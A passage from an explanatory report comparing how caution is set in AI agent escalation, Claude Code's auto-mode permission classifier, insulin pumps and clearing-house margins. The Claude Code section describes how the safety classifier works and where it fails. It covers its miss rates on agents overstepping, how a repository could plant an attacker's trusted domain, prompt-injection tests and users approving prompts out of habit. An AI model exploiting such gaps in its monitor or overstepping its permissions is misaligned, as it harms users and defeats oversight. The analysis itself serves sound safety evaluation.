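Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where acting and escalating cost the same, the expected loss from a wrong estimate is at most the error cost times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. A ten-point gap could therefore cost the hospital up to $25 per decision, although it cost only $2.50 in the earlier example. The worst cases occur when the agent is confidently wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of failing cases in a simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. An owner who saw only the escalation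 rate might think the agent had improved.

### Uncertain costs and open-ended tasks

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume known, fixed costs. If the cost of an error is uncertain but unrelated to whether the agent is right, the formula still works with the average error cost. Suppose a wrong cancellation costs the office $20 nine times in ten and $2,000 otherwise. The average is $218, which raises the threshold from 75% to 97.7%. If the agent can recognise beforehand which subscriptions would be expensive to cancel wrongly, the office can keep the 75% threshold for the others. Gupta tested 16 combinations of both costs. In those where the simple classifier used a score threshold, the best threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.88. A review also costs more when the reviewers are busy, so the right threshold can change within a day.

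The tasks were also binary, with a finished prediction to accept or hand over. In longer tasks, an agent may first have to notice that it lacks some information, and an escalation threshold cannot help if it doesn't. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes necessary details from tasks and lets agents ask a person for them. With complete information, agents passed 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts. When they had to judge when to ask, they passed only 4% to 24%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask more selectively improved its judgement, so the skill can be taught.

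## Permission checks in the Claude Code coding agent

In the escalation experiments, a language model decided whether to ask a person about its own predictions. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask its user before running most commands. In *auto mode*, which Anthropic released in March 2026, a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions and makes that decision instead. Users adapt the classifier to their environment mostly by writing sentences rather than setting numbers.

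New sessions on individual and team plans began defaulting to auto mode in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists auto mode as the default on every plan. Sessions still start with manual approval, however, in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

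### How an action gets approved

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first checks the user's own rules, which can allow a command, block it or require the user's approval. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the working directory, where version control makes changes easy to review. The classifier checks most other actions, mainly shell commands and network requests. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

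Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's instructions and the agent's proposed commands. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March, describes a permission check with two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs toward blocking. The second reasons at length about any action the first has flagged, and can let it through. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be from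 about 9% to 30%.

Whether the second stage is worth having depends on the environment, but Anthropic made one choice for all users. The stage prevents about eight false blocks per 100 safe actions and adds about ten misses per 100 dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it is worth having only when a miss does less harm than about 780 false blocks. A false block usually means one retry, so the second stage makes sense in a scratch project but is doubtful next to a production database.

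### What users can tell the classifier

Anthropic's configuration reference divides the description of an environment into three kinds of entry. Users write the entries in plain prose, as they would describe their systems to a new engineer.

| Kind of entry | Examples | If the entry is blank |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Repositories, internal domains, cloud storage, package registries | Only the working directory and the servers already linked to its repository count as trusted |
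| Sensitivity | Personal data, production machines, protected infrastructure | Broad heuristics apply: any machine with "prod" in its name counts as production |
| Context | Network posture, repository visibility, limits on what the machine can reach | The classifier assumes an ordinary developer's machine with open internet access and, usually, a private repository |

Suppose a team runs an online shop. Its agent uploads test reports to a cloud storage bucket, and the shop's orders are in a database on a machine called orders-live. With blank entries, the classifier is too strict about the bucket, blocking the uploads because the bucket is not on the trusted list. It may also be too lax about the database because the name heuristic doesn't cover orders-live, although another rule, such as the one against production migrations, may still stop a dangerous command.

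The team can fix both problems with two entries, but the second needs care. Once somebody names specific production machines, the rules cover only those machines and no longer use the heuristic. If the team lists orders-live and forgets prod-backup, prod-backup loses the protection it had. A gap like this in the sensitivity list makes the agent less cautious and may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, whereas the team notices a gap in the trust list because the overly cautious classifier keeps blocking useful work.

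Assuming that a repository is private can also make the permission check either stricter or more lenient. The classifier stops private material from reaching public places, but it accepts a private repository as a destination for confidential material, which is too lenient if the repository is actually public. Secrets and personal data have stricter rules that still apply when the repository is private. The agent could look up the repository's visibility, but Claude Code doesn't send the result of that command to the classifier, so the user has to state in a message that the repository is public.

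Entries about the machine matter most when the agent runs in a container or on a shared cluster. The user can list the hosts the agent may contact and the identity it works under. The classifier blocks requests for the machine's own credentials until an entry names that identity.

### Drafting the entries from recent sessions

A user can write the entries by hand or run `/auto-mode-setup`, which drafts them. The command reads the project's instructions, its README and configuration files, the addresses of its linked repositories, and the user's existing permission settings. It also collects the hosts, storage buckets and command names from commands the agent ran in recent sessions. With the user's consent, it scans the first word of each command in the shell history and the names of other repositories on the machine.

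The resulting setting is specific to the environment, but it is based on records of where the agent has worked, which can differ from where it should work. If the agent once used another department's storage bucket by mistake, the draft could list that bucket as trusted. The user has to catch this error. They can only accept or discard the draft as a whole, and if they accept it, they can then edit individual entries in the saved file.

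Claude Code offers to run the tool after the classifier has blocked several actions in an environment with no entries. It doesn't make the offer when the classifier has allowed a harmful action. The feedback therefore favours less caution, unlike the online update rule for robots, which raised caution after every loss.

The tool also saves its entries in the user's personal settings, which apply to every project on the machine. Suppose a freelancer runs it while working for one client and accepts that client's storage bucket as trusted. The bucket stays trusted when she works for a second client, so the agent could upload the second client's code to it. She can prevent this by adding to the entry, since entries are prose, that the bucket is only for the first client's files, or by loading separate settings when she starts a session. Unless she does one of these, the "environment" in these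 settings is a person or an organisation, which may be much broader than a single codebase.

### What stays the same everywhere

The classifier also has global rules. A *soft denial* blocks destructive actions that a user might want, such as force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. The user can lift it with a specific request such as "force-push this branch", but not with a general one such as "clean up the repo". A *hard denial* applies even if the user specifically requests the action. The built-in one blocks sending code or secrets to an untrusted destination. To bypass it, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

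The agent can't bypass hard denials, but the owner of the settings can change them. An organisation can add its own, and a user who rewrites the list without the defaults removes the built-in rule. Organisations that need a firmer limit can set deny rules centrally. Claude Code applies those rules before it consults the classifier, and individual developers can't override them. A central soft denial is weaker, because a developer's own exception can cancel it.

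Claude Code's clearest numerical caution parameters are also the same in every environment. It goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, and nobody can configure either number. If false blocks were independent, with a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would almost never happen, and twenty would take about 5,000 harmless actions. But false blocks cluster when the configuration is missing an entry, so an agent in an unconfigured environment reaches the limits much sooner. In the shop example, an agent that tried three ways of uploading the same test report could reach the first limit within a minute.

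When auto mode reaches a limit, Claude Code shows the user the next action and turns auto mode back on if they approve it. In an unattended run, the agent skips the blocked action and continues its other work.

Global defaults can also change for a team that has configured nothing. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced some of the rules that shipped at launch. One of them blocked direct pushes to a repository's main branch because they bypass review by a colleague. The current rules allow them. A team that relied on the old rule now has to add its own prompt, and the simplest such prompt misses pushes that the agent writes in an unusual form.

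### Why the repository can't set its own trust list

Teams usually keep a project's settings in its repository so that everyone shares them. The classifier ignores any trust entries or rules for the classifier in those settings. It accepts them only from the user's personal settings, the organisation's central settings or a file that the user names when starting the session.

The classifier doesn't accept trusted domains from a repository's settings, because the environment could then loosen the limits on the agent. Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar repository whose settings list an attacker's server as a trusted domain. If the classifier accepted that entry, it would treat uploads to the server as internal, and the agent could send private code there. A build script could also add the same entry later. For similar reasons, a repository's settings can't turn on auto mode, and the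 agent's attempts to edit protected configuration files go to the classifier even if a rule would normally allow them.

In the statistical examples, a measurement of the environment could be noisy or out of date, but nobody had falsified it. A repository, however, may contain text written by someone who wants the agent to be careless, and collecting more of that text doesn't make it more reliable.

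The separation is incomplete. The classifier still reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the repository may contain, and the setup tool uses the same file for its drafts. Teams can also keep ordinary permission rules in the repository, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows any Python command, but leaves narrower ones in force. A rule that allows `npm test` lets the agent run whatever test script the project defines, without a check by the classifier. Users can turn on a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, though this adds some delay.

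### Anthropic's tests of people and the classifier

Anthropic's main evidence is a study of 1,053 professional testers it hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

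The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same ones. The table shows the overlap, calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of stopped commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. As with reviewers of escalated cases, the testers' overall catch rate overstates how well they would do on the commands the classifier misses.

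The testers also became less careful as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The study probably exaggerates the difference for a careful developer working on her own code, because the testers had no data of their own to lose and had not built the systems they were working on. The test also measured only missed dangers, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The low rate of false blocks comes from the separate test on Anthropic's employees, whose systems may be easier or harder for the classifier to interpret than those of other companies.

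In a second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

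These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they may not be proportional to the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety system flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have the same overall rate of serious harm. Users also chose their mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The comparison is still useful because it involves real work, and the gap persisted at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

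Work by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, provided the closest thing to a test of whether information about the environment helps the classifier. Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a second set it had kept back. On the second set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and newly missed about 2% of those it had caught. The added context probably helped, but Anthropic added rules on handling data at the same time, and the results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

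Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without permission checks, so the classifier had almost no room to lower the success rate.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests of its own product, and some independent tests of auto mode have produced less favourable results. Anthropic's tests can support using a good classifier as a default for everyone, but they don't show how much a team gains by filling in the classifier's entries, because none of them compares configured environments with unconfigured ones. Measuring that gain would require running the same actions with and without the entries, and counting both the actions wrongly blocked and those wrongly allowed.

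Willison objects to the approach itself because a model's verdicts are not deterministic. He prefers a sandbox, which restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. A sandbox and the classifier can be used together. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

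### Do users learn or just stop reading?

Users had been adjusting their own caution long before auto mode became the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the February study behind the earlier figure on irreversible actions, followed people who had signed up for Claude Code after mid-September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between two messages from the user.)

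Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method with experience, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. If so, they are doing informally what a developer does when she lowers a threshold as the local record grows. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, gives this interpretation some support. The agent took about 12 actions per message from an expert and five per message from a novice, with a gap in every kind of work. Expert sessions also succeeded more often. But the study measured users' knowledge of the task, not their knowledge of how much damage the agent could do.

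Use of automatic approval may have risen with experience for other reasons. The original settings required approval for every action, and Anthropic acknowledges that some new users may have taken a while to find the setting that changes this. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in the five months before publication must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, in which case the increase partly reflects which users stayed.

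The interruptions are also weak evidence of supervision. An agent that doesn't stop for approval works longer in each turn, which gives the user more time to interrupt it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither category measures how often users stopped a dangerous action.

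By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic had reported in March. Most commands are harmless, and a perfectly careful user might approve even more, so the high rate alone doesn't prove inattention. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks, which is more informative because it shows that they do use their judgement when a question seems worth the effort.

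Many users had also written rules that made most permission prompts unnecessary. In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing whole programming languages, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. Someone who judged the risk of each command separately would have little reason to allow them all at once.

Interviews and damage reports suggest that users tire of permission prompts. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without making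 its effects clear. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script contains. Some of these users may have wanted to assess the risk but lacked the information to do so.

The tester study gives the best evidence that people approve prompts out of habit, because testers' attention fell within a single session even though the inserted commands remained clearly dangerous. Fifty harmless prompts give a tester reason to expect another harmless one, but a tester who reads a destructive command should still see the danger. Growing trust and growing inattention can both raise the approval rate, so a higher rate alone doesn't justify lowering an agent's caution.

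A user who adapted to each environment would approve commands automatically in a disposable project and check them by hand near customer data. The February curves can't show whether people do this, because they combine all of a user's projects. Future curves will also be harder to interpret because new sessions now start in auto mode, so a beginner who never changes a setting will see almost as few prompts as an expert who chose to remove them.

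## Insulin pumps that dose by themselves

An automated insulin pump works in one patient's body and measures its glucose every few minutes, whereas Claude Code's users describe their environment in words. In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so the patient has to supply it. Too much insulin can lower glucose within an hour or two to a level that causes confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Too little does most of its damage over years, to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but a complete lack can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within a day or so. A more cautious pump gives less insulin, so its patient has fewer episodes of low glucose but spends more hours with high glucose.

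### From a glucose reading to a dose

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube. The algorithm controls two kinds of insulin dose. Basal, or background, insulin imitates the low, continuous supply from a healthy pancreas. Correction doses bring down glucose that is already too high. Most patients still have to tell the pump when they eat, because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it.

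Doctors judge the result by how long glucose stays within certain limits. The usual goals are more than 70% of the time between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), called *time in range*, and less than 4% (about 58 minutes a day) below 70, called *time below range*. Less than 1% of the time should be below 54.

### What makes a pump more or less cautious

The *glucose target* is the level the algorithm steers towards. A higher target leaves more room above the danger zone.

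The *active insulin time* is how long the algorithm assumes a dose keeps working. Suppose a patient's glucose is 200 mg/dL, her target is 100, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50. She needs 2 units, but she had 2 units an hour ago. A simple pump might assume that insulin wears off at a steady rate. If its active insulin time is four hours, it counts 1.5 units as still working and gives 0.5. If the time is set to two hours, it counts 1 unit as still working and gives 1. Keeping the two-hour setting but raising the target to 120 would reduce the dose to 0.6 units.

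Rapid-acting insulin generally works for longer than two hours in everyone, so setting active insulin time to two hours is a choice about how aggressively the pump should correct high blood sugar, even though the setting's name suggests a measurable property of the patient.

*Dose limits* cap what the pump may give, whatever the algorithm calculates. They are floors on caution.

The table compares Medtronic's MiniMed 780G with Beta Bionics' iLet. The details come from the iLet's clearance document, FDA (2023), and the FDA's decision summary for the 780G's algorithm, which Innolitics reproduces.

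| | MiniMed 780G | iLet |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose target | 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL, set with a clinician | 120 by default; the user can choose 110 or 130 |
| Active insulin time | 2 to 8 hours, set with a clinician | No such setting |
| Basal insulin | Calculated by the device | Calculated by the device, up to 11.5 units an hour |
| Meal dose | From the carbohydrates the user enters and a ratio set with a clinician | From the user's description of a meal as "usual", "more" or "less", up to 24 units |
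| Automatic correction | Calculated every 5 minutes | Calculated every 5 minutes, up to 3 units from a sensor reading |

Both devices measure how much insulin the patient needs, but neither sets its own level of caution. *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed 780G recommended settings* (Bassi, Spacco and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 780G sets its basal rate largely from the insulin the patient needed over the previous five to seven days. Its approved users need between 8 and 250 units a day, a thirtyfold range. B is therefore very large for insulin need, and even a rough measurement beats any default dose. The available glucose targets, by contrast, span only 20 mg/dL. The online update rule for robots would change the target after a low, but neither pump does this.

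### A pump that starts from body weight

A new iLet user enters only her weight. The device starts dosing immediately and keeps adapting. She cannot change a dose or add one through the pump.

Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 219 people aged 6 and over to the iLet and 107 to their usual treatment with a glucose sensor for 13 weeks. About 30% of the usual-treatment group already used another automated system.

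| | iLet: before | iLet: during | Usual care: before | Usual care: during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time in range | 51% | 65% | 51% | 54% |
| Median time below 70 mg/dL | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 187 | 164 | 190 | 181 |
| Spread of mean glucose between people (standard deviation) | 40 | 15 | 42 | 32 |

The iLet increased time in range by 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day, after adjustment for differences at the start. Glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure of average glucose over about three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care.

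The most important result here is in the last row, where patients on the iLet ended up much more alike than patients on usual care, as one would expect if the device found each person's dose. But the trial compared a whole system with usual care, so it can't show how much of the gain came from adapting to the individual.

It also provides little evidence about the worst outcome, a low so severe that the person needs someone's help. Ten iLet users and two people in usual care had severe lows, at rates of 17.7 and 10.8 events per 100 person-years. With only 13 events in all, the iLet's true rate could be anywhere from less than half the usual-care rate to about six times it.

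Two children spent long periods with high glucose even though the iLet was giving the most insulin its algorithm allowed. Their doctors prescribed an additional long-acting insulin. The dose limits protect patients against a faulty sensor or a bad calculation, but they were too strict for these two children, and the device could not loosen them.

The iLet's rate of low blood sugar since launch looks similar to the trial's. Beta Bionics' *Real World Data* gives a median of 0.28% of time below 54 mg/dL in the first year. Those users started with worse glucose control than the trial's participants, with an average glycated haemoglobin of 8.5%, according to Audioboom's *Real-World Impact of iLet Bionic Pancreas, With Steven Russell, MD, PhD*.

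### The case for one assertive setting

The 780G offers more choice, and its manufacturer recommends the least cautious combination, a target of 100 mg/dL and an active insulin time of two hours. In the largest study of these settings, *Celebrating the Data from 100,000 Real-World Users of the MiniMed 780G System*, Choudhary, Arrieta and colleagues (2024) analysed data that 101,629 users in 34 countries uploaded over three years. They looked separately at users who kept both recommended settings at least 95% of the time.

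| | All users | Users on the recommended settings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time in range | 72.3% | 78.8% |
| Users with more than 70% in range | 62.5% | 86.3% |
| Mean time below 70 mg/dL | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Mean time below 54 mg/dL | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Users on the recommended settings spent 94 more minutes a day with their glucose in range and only three more minutes below 70 mg/dL. Users were not randomly assigned to their settings. If they had been, this would be a very strong argument for giving everyone the recommended ones.

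But patients and their clinicians chose the settings. Suppose the setting has no effect. Of 100 patients, 50 are steady and spend 80% of their time in range, while the other 50 are unsteady and spend 66%. Clinicians give the assertive setting to 18 of the steady patients and two of the unsteady ones. The patients on that setting average 78.6%, compared with 73% for all 100. This difference of 5.6 percentage points is almost as large as the observed gap.

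If clinicians chose assertive settings mainly for patients whose glucose was too high, those settings could instead look worse for time in range than they are. For lows, they probably look safer than they are, because patients who often have lows are unlikely to get them and patients with high glucose have fewer lows to begin with. The analysis also leaves out anyone who tried the settings and soon switched back, since it includes only patients who kept their settings 95% of the time.

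The study shows that many patients use the assertive setting and have few lows. It can't show how much a particular patient would gain from that setting, or that patients whose clinicians chose a more cautious one would have been just as safe on it.

Beta Bionics's *iLet Real-World Data Speaks for Itself* advises doctors to ask whether results depend on specific settings and what share of users have them. This is good advice, though it also suits the company, which sells a pump with few settings. For the 780G, that share was 42% (8,558 of 20,245 users) in company data up to April 2026. MiniMed's *What's driving your Time in Range?* cites these data and warns against extrapolating to new patients.

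### How much the settings themselves add

Studies that follow the same people on two settings avoid most of this problem. In Carlson, Sherr and colleagues' *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2022), 157 people aged 14 to 75 used a prototype of the 780G's algorithm for about 90 days, half with a target of 100 and half with 120. The order of the targets was random, according to the review *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*.

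Time in range was 74.5% over the whole period and 75.4% at the lower target, which implies about 73.6% at the higher one. The lower target therefore added about 1.8 percentage points, or 26 minutes a day, without increasing time below range. Participants with a two-hour active insulin time spent even more time in range, but the trial did not randomise that setting.

Bassi and colleagues followed 91 children and young adults at a clinic in Genoa who switched to the recommended settings. Most already had a target of 100 mg/dL, so the main change was shortening the time setting from three hours to two. Three months later, their time in range had risen from 71.9% to 75.0%. Time between 54 and 69 mg/dL was 1.7%, compared with 1.6% before, and nobody had a severe low. There was no comparison group, and the study included only patients who had kept the new settings for the full three months, so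 anyone who switched back after several lows would not appear in the results.

Together, these two changes add about five points, but few patients would gain that much because many already use one of the two settings. The real-world gap is larger, at 6.5 points, even though it compares the recommended settings with an average that includes people already using them. Some of that gap is probably due to differences between the people who chose the recommended settings and those who didn't.

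National figures show the same pattern. Bassi and colleagues cite a study comparing 1,304 Polish users with 55,659 from other European countries. The Polish users spent 79.1% of their time in range, and the others 73.0%. That study's researchers largely attributed the difference to the recommended settings, which up to 20% of Polish users had, compared with 6% of the others. But if the settings add seven points for each person who uses them, having 14 percentage points more users on them would raise the Polish average by only about one point. Something else, such as training or intermediate settings, must account for most of the other five.

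An assertive setting also helps when users forget to dose for a meal, an advantage that averages over ordinary days can hide. MiniMed (2026) reported that users on the recommended settings spent 76.3% of their time in range even on days when they forgot. This was again a self-selected group, and the pump's labelling still requires users to announce their meals.

For most adults and teenagers, one assertive default would probably work at least as well as the settings that clinicians now choose individually. Bassi and colleagues think many clinicians choose more cautious settings because they fear low blood sugar, and both within-person studies suggest that this fear is exaggerated for typical patients. But clinicians' current choices may be far from the best individual settings, and none of these studies assigned some patients to a common setting and others to an individual one.

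A low target is also less risky with an automated pump than with injections, because the pump can reduce or stop basal insulin when glucose falls, though it cannot take back insulin it has already given.

### Patients who need a different setting

Both within-person studies left out the patients at greatest risk. Carlson and colleagues excluded anyone who had recently been unconscious, had a seizure or gone to hospital because of a severe low, and anyone who could not feel a low coming. The Genoa clinic did not offer the switch to patients who had had a severe low in the past year or who spent more than 10% of their time below range. The results therefore do not support using the assertive setting for these patients.

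Among the rest, young children are the clearest exception. Ware, Bergford and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, studied 8,604 users of CamAPS FX, a phone app that controls a pump. Its default target is 105 mg/dL, and users can set it anywhere from 80 to 198 for each half-hour of the day. In the table, the first figure is mean time in range and the second is median time below 70 mg/dL.

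| Target (mg/dL) | Under 7 | 18–22 | 23–65 | 66 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–99 | 71% / 4.2% | 71% / 2.5% | 79% / 2.9% | 85% / 1.8% |
| 100–119 | 65% / 3.6% | 66% / 1.9% | 74% / 2.0% | 78% / 1.3% |
| 120–139 | 64% / 3.0% | 64% / 1.5% | 70% / 1.3% | 76% / 0.8% |
| 140–159 | 62% / 2.6% | 62% / 1.3% | 65% / 1.0% | 70% / 0.4% |

No target met both goals for the youngest children. A target low enough to keep them in range 70% of the time also put them below range more than 4% of the time. Young adults met both goals only with a target below the default. These users chose their own targets too, and parents who see many lows probably raise the target. That would add lows to the high-target groups, so a higher target may prevent more lows than the table shows.

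Older children show a milder version of the same pattern. Bassi and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the 780G in which users under 15 on the recommended settings spent 3.6% of their time below range, close to the 4% limit. With a target of 110 and the same two-hour insulin time, time below range was 2.7% and time in range was 76.5%, compared with 78.9% on the recommended settings. Bassi and colleagues suggest that starting younger patients at 110 may be prudent. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System*, a 2025 trial that lowered participants' target from 120 to 100, time below range rose slightly in children but not in adults.

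Older adults met both goals at every target in the table, including the lowest. Glucose readings alone can't settle whether they should use that target, because the choice also depends on how much harm a low would do. A fall during a low can do far more harm to a frail person of 80 than to someone of 30. Volčanšek, Vidmar and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Insulin delivery characteristics and glycemic control in older adults* that doctors must weigh tight control against the vulnerabilities of age.

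Severe lows are too rare to help much with choosing a target. Ware and colleagues found 11 reports of them in more than 500,000 days of use. Targets below 100 accounted for about an eighth of those days but four of the 11 reports, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Seven of the 11 seemed to result from users giving themselves too much insulin by hand.

### What regulators let the device change

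A pump may adjust doses every five minutes without anyone approving each change, but only for the patients and within the limits that FDA has reviewed. The agency's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data that represent the intended users. The label must warn against use in children except where evidence shows that such use is safe. The device must log every dosing command and remain safe when it receives data outside the expected range.

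These requirements lead to different limits for different products. In the United States, the iLet is cleared for people with type 1 diabetes from age 6, and the 780G's algorithm from age 7. The FDA's summary also rules out automatic dosing with the 780G for anyone who needs less than 8 or more than 250 units of insulin a day, and small dosing errors matter most for people at the lower end.

A new kind of patient or insulin needs its own evidence. Medtronic's *FDA Clears MiniMed 780G System to Enable Integration with the Instinct Sensor* (2025) announced approval for type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Carlson's and Bassi's participants all had type 1, so their results don't show which settings suit these patients. Desang's *More FDA wins for MiniMed 780G in USA* (2026) reports a later clearance for ultra-rapid insulins. A faster insulin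 changes how long a dose works, so the best active insulin time could change too. Under its rule, the FDA asks for data on each insulin, or a clinical reason why none are needed.

When the FDA cleared the 780G's algorithm in August 2025, it also accepted a plan for changes that Medtronic could make later. The plan covers connections to new sensors and pumps but not the dosing rule, so Medtronic could not use it to introduce a pump that lowers its own glucose target after a month without low blood glucose.

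## Clearing-house margins: caution set from measured volatility

After a buyer and a seller agree on a financial contract, a clearing house becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller, so it still owes one of them if the other goes bankrupt. To protect itself, it collects a deposit called initial margin from each participant. At most clearing houses, margin requirements fall automatically when prices have been calm, unlike an insulin pump's glucose target. Financial markets have tested such rules for years, most severely in March 2020.

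### What the deposit has to cover

Clearing houses collect two kinds of margin. *Variation margin* settles gains and losses that have already occurred. The losing side pays it, usually every day, and in derivatives markets the clearing house passes it on to the winning side. *Initial margin* stays with the clearing house. It covers the further loss that could build up after a participant defaults, while the clearing house sells or hedges the defaulter's positions, which usually takes a few days.

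The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 153/2013* (2012) defines the confidence level for this deposit as the percentage of price movements it must cover. Most clearing houses for futures and other exchange-traded derivatives use 99%, according to BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Review of margining practices* (2022), a joint study by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and two other international standard-setters.

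If daily returns follow a normal distribution and the clearing house needs one day to close a position, the rule is

margin = 2.33 × σ,

where σ is the volatility, or standard deviation, of daily returns. With σ at 1%, a participant with a $100 million position deposits $2.3 million. The 99% works like a global default, while σ comes from the recent prices of each product. A larger deposit makes the clearing house safer but ties up more of its participants' money.

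### Why margin is lowest just before a shock

Nobody can observe volatility directly, so the clearing house has to estimate it from past returns. One common formula, used by Murphy, Vasios and Vause (2016), in *A comparative analysis of tools to limit the procyclicality of initial margin*, a Bank of England working paper, is

σₜ² = 0.97σₜ₋₁² + 0.03xₜ₋₁²,

where x is the daily return. Each new day gets 3% of the weight, and the influence of older days fades.

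Suppose true volatility has been 1% for a long time and rises overnight to 4%. The right margin jumps from 2.3% to 9.3% of the position, but the formula's margin on average reaches only about 5.2% after ten trading days and 7.4% after thirty. Once calm returns, the margin falls just as gradually, reaching 3.0% after a hundred days. The margin is therefore lowest after a long calm and stays there until the next shock.

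Margin requirements fall in good times and rise in bad ones, a pattern economists call *procyclicality*. As a result, the clearing house holds too little margin at the start of a shock, then demands much more from participants just when cash is hardest to find. Those who can't pay must default or sell some of their positions, and their sales can push prices further, which raises measured volatility and margin again.

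A slower formula reduces the jump but widens the initial gap. If each new day had a weight of 1% instead of 3%, margin would reach only 3.6% after ten days of stress.

### The rise in March 2020

As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the main American, European and British share indices fell more than 30% below their recent peaks. Between the end of February and the middle of March, the initial margin that clearing houses required rose by about $300 billion, or 40%. The increase was 62% for exchange-traded derivatives and about 20% for interest-rate swaps and currency products.

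To separate the models' reaction from changes in trading, BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO asked clearing houses how much margin they would have required each day if participants had kept their positions from the start of March. Margin on these unchanged positions rose about as much as actual margin, so most of the increase came from volatility and the models' response to it. Some of the largest clearing houses raised their requirements by more than 50% within five days. Among those with a self-imposed limit on increases over such a period, the limits ranged from 25% to 80%.

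The higher margin did protect the clearing houses. Losses sometimes exceeded the deposits that would have covered them, but the excess was generally less than 15% of the clearing house's default fund, a shared reserve that its members pay into. The worst figure was 30%, at a clearing house for debt securities. In the European Union, no clearing house had to start its default procedures, as the European Securities and Markets Authority noted in ESMA's *Review of the RTS with respect to the procyclicality of CCP margin* (2023). ("CCP" stands for central counterparty, the formal name for a clearing house.)

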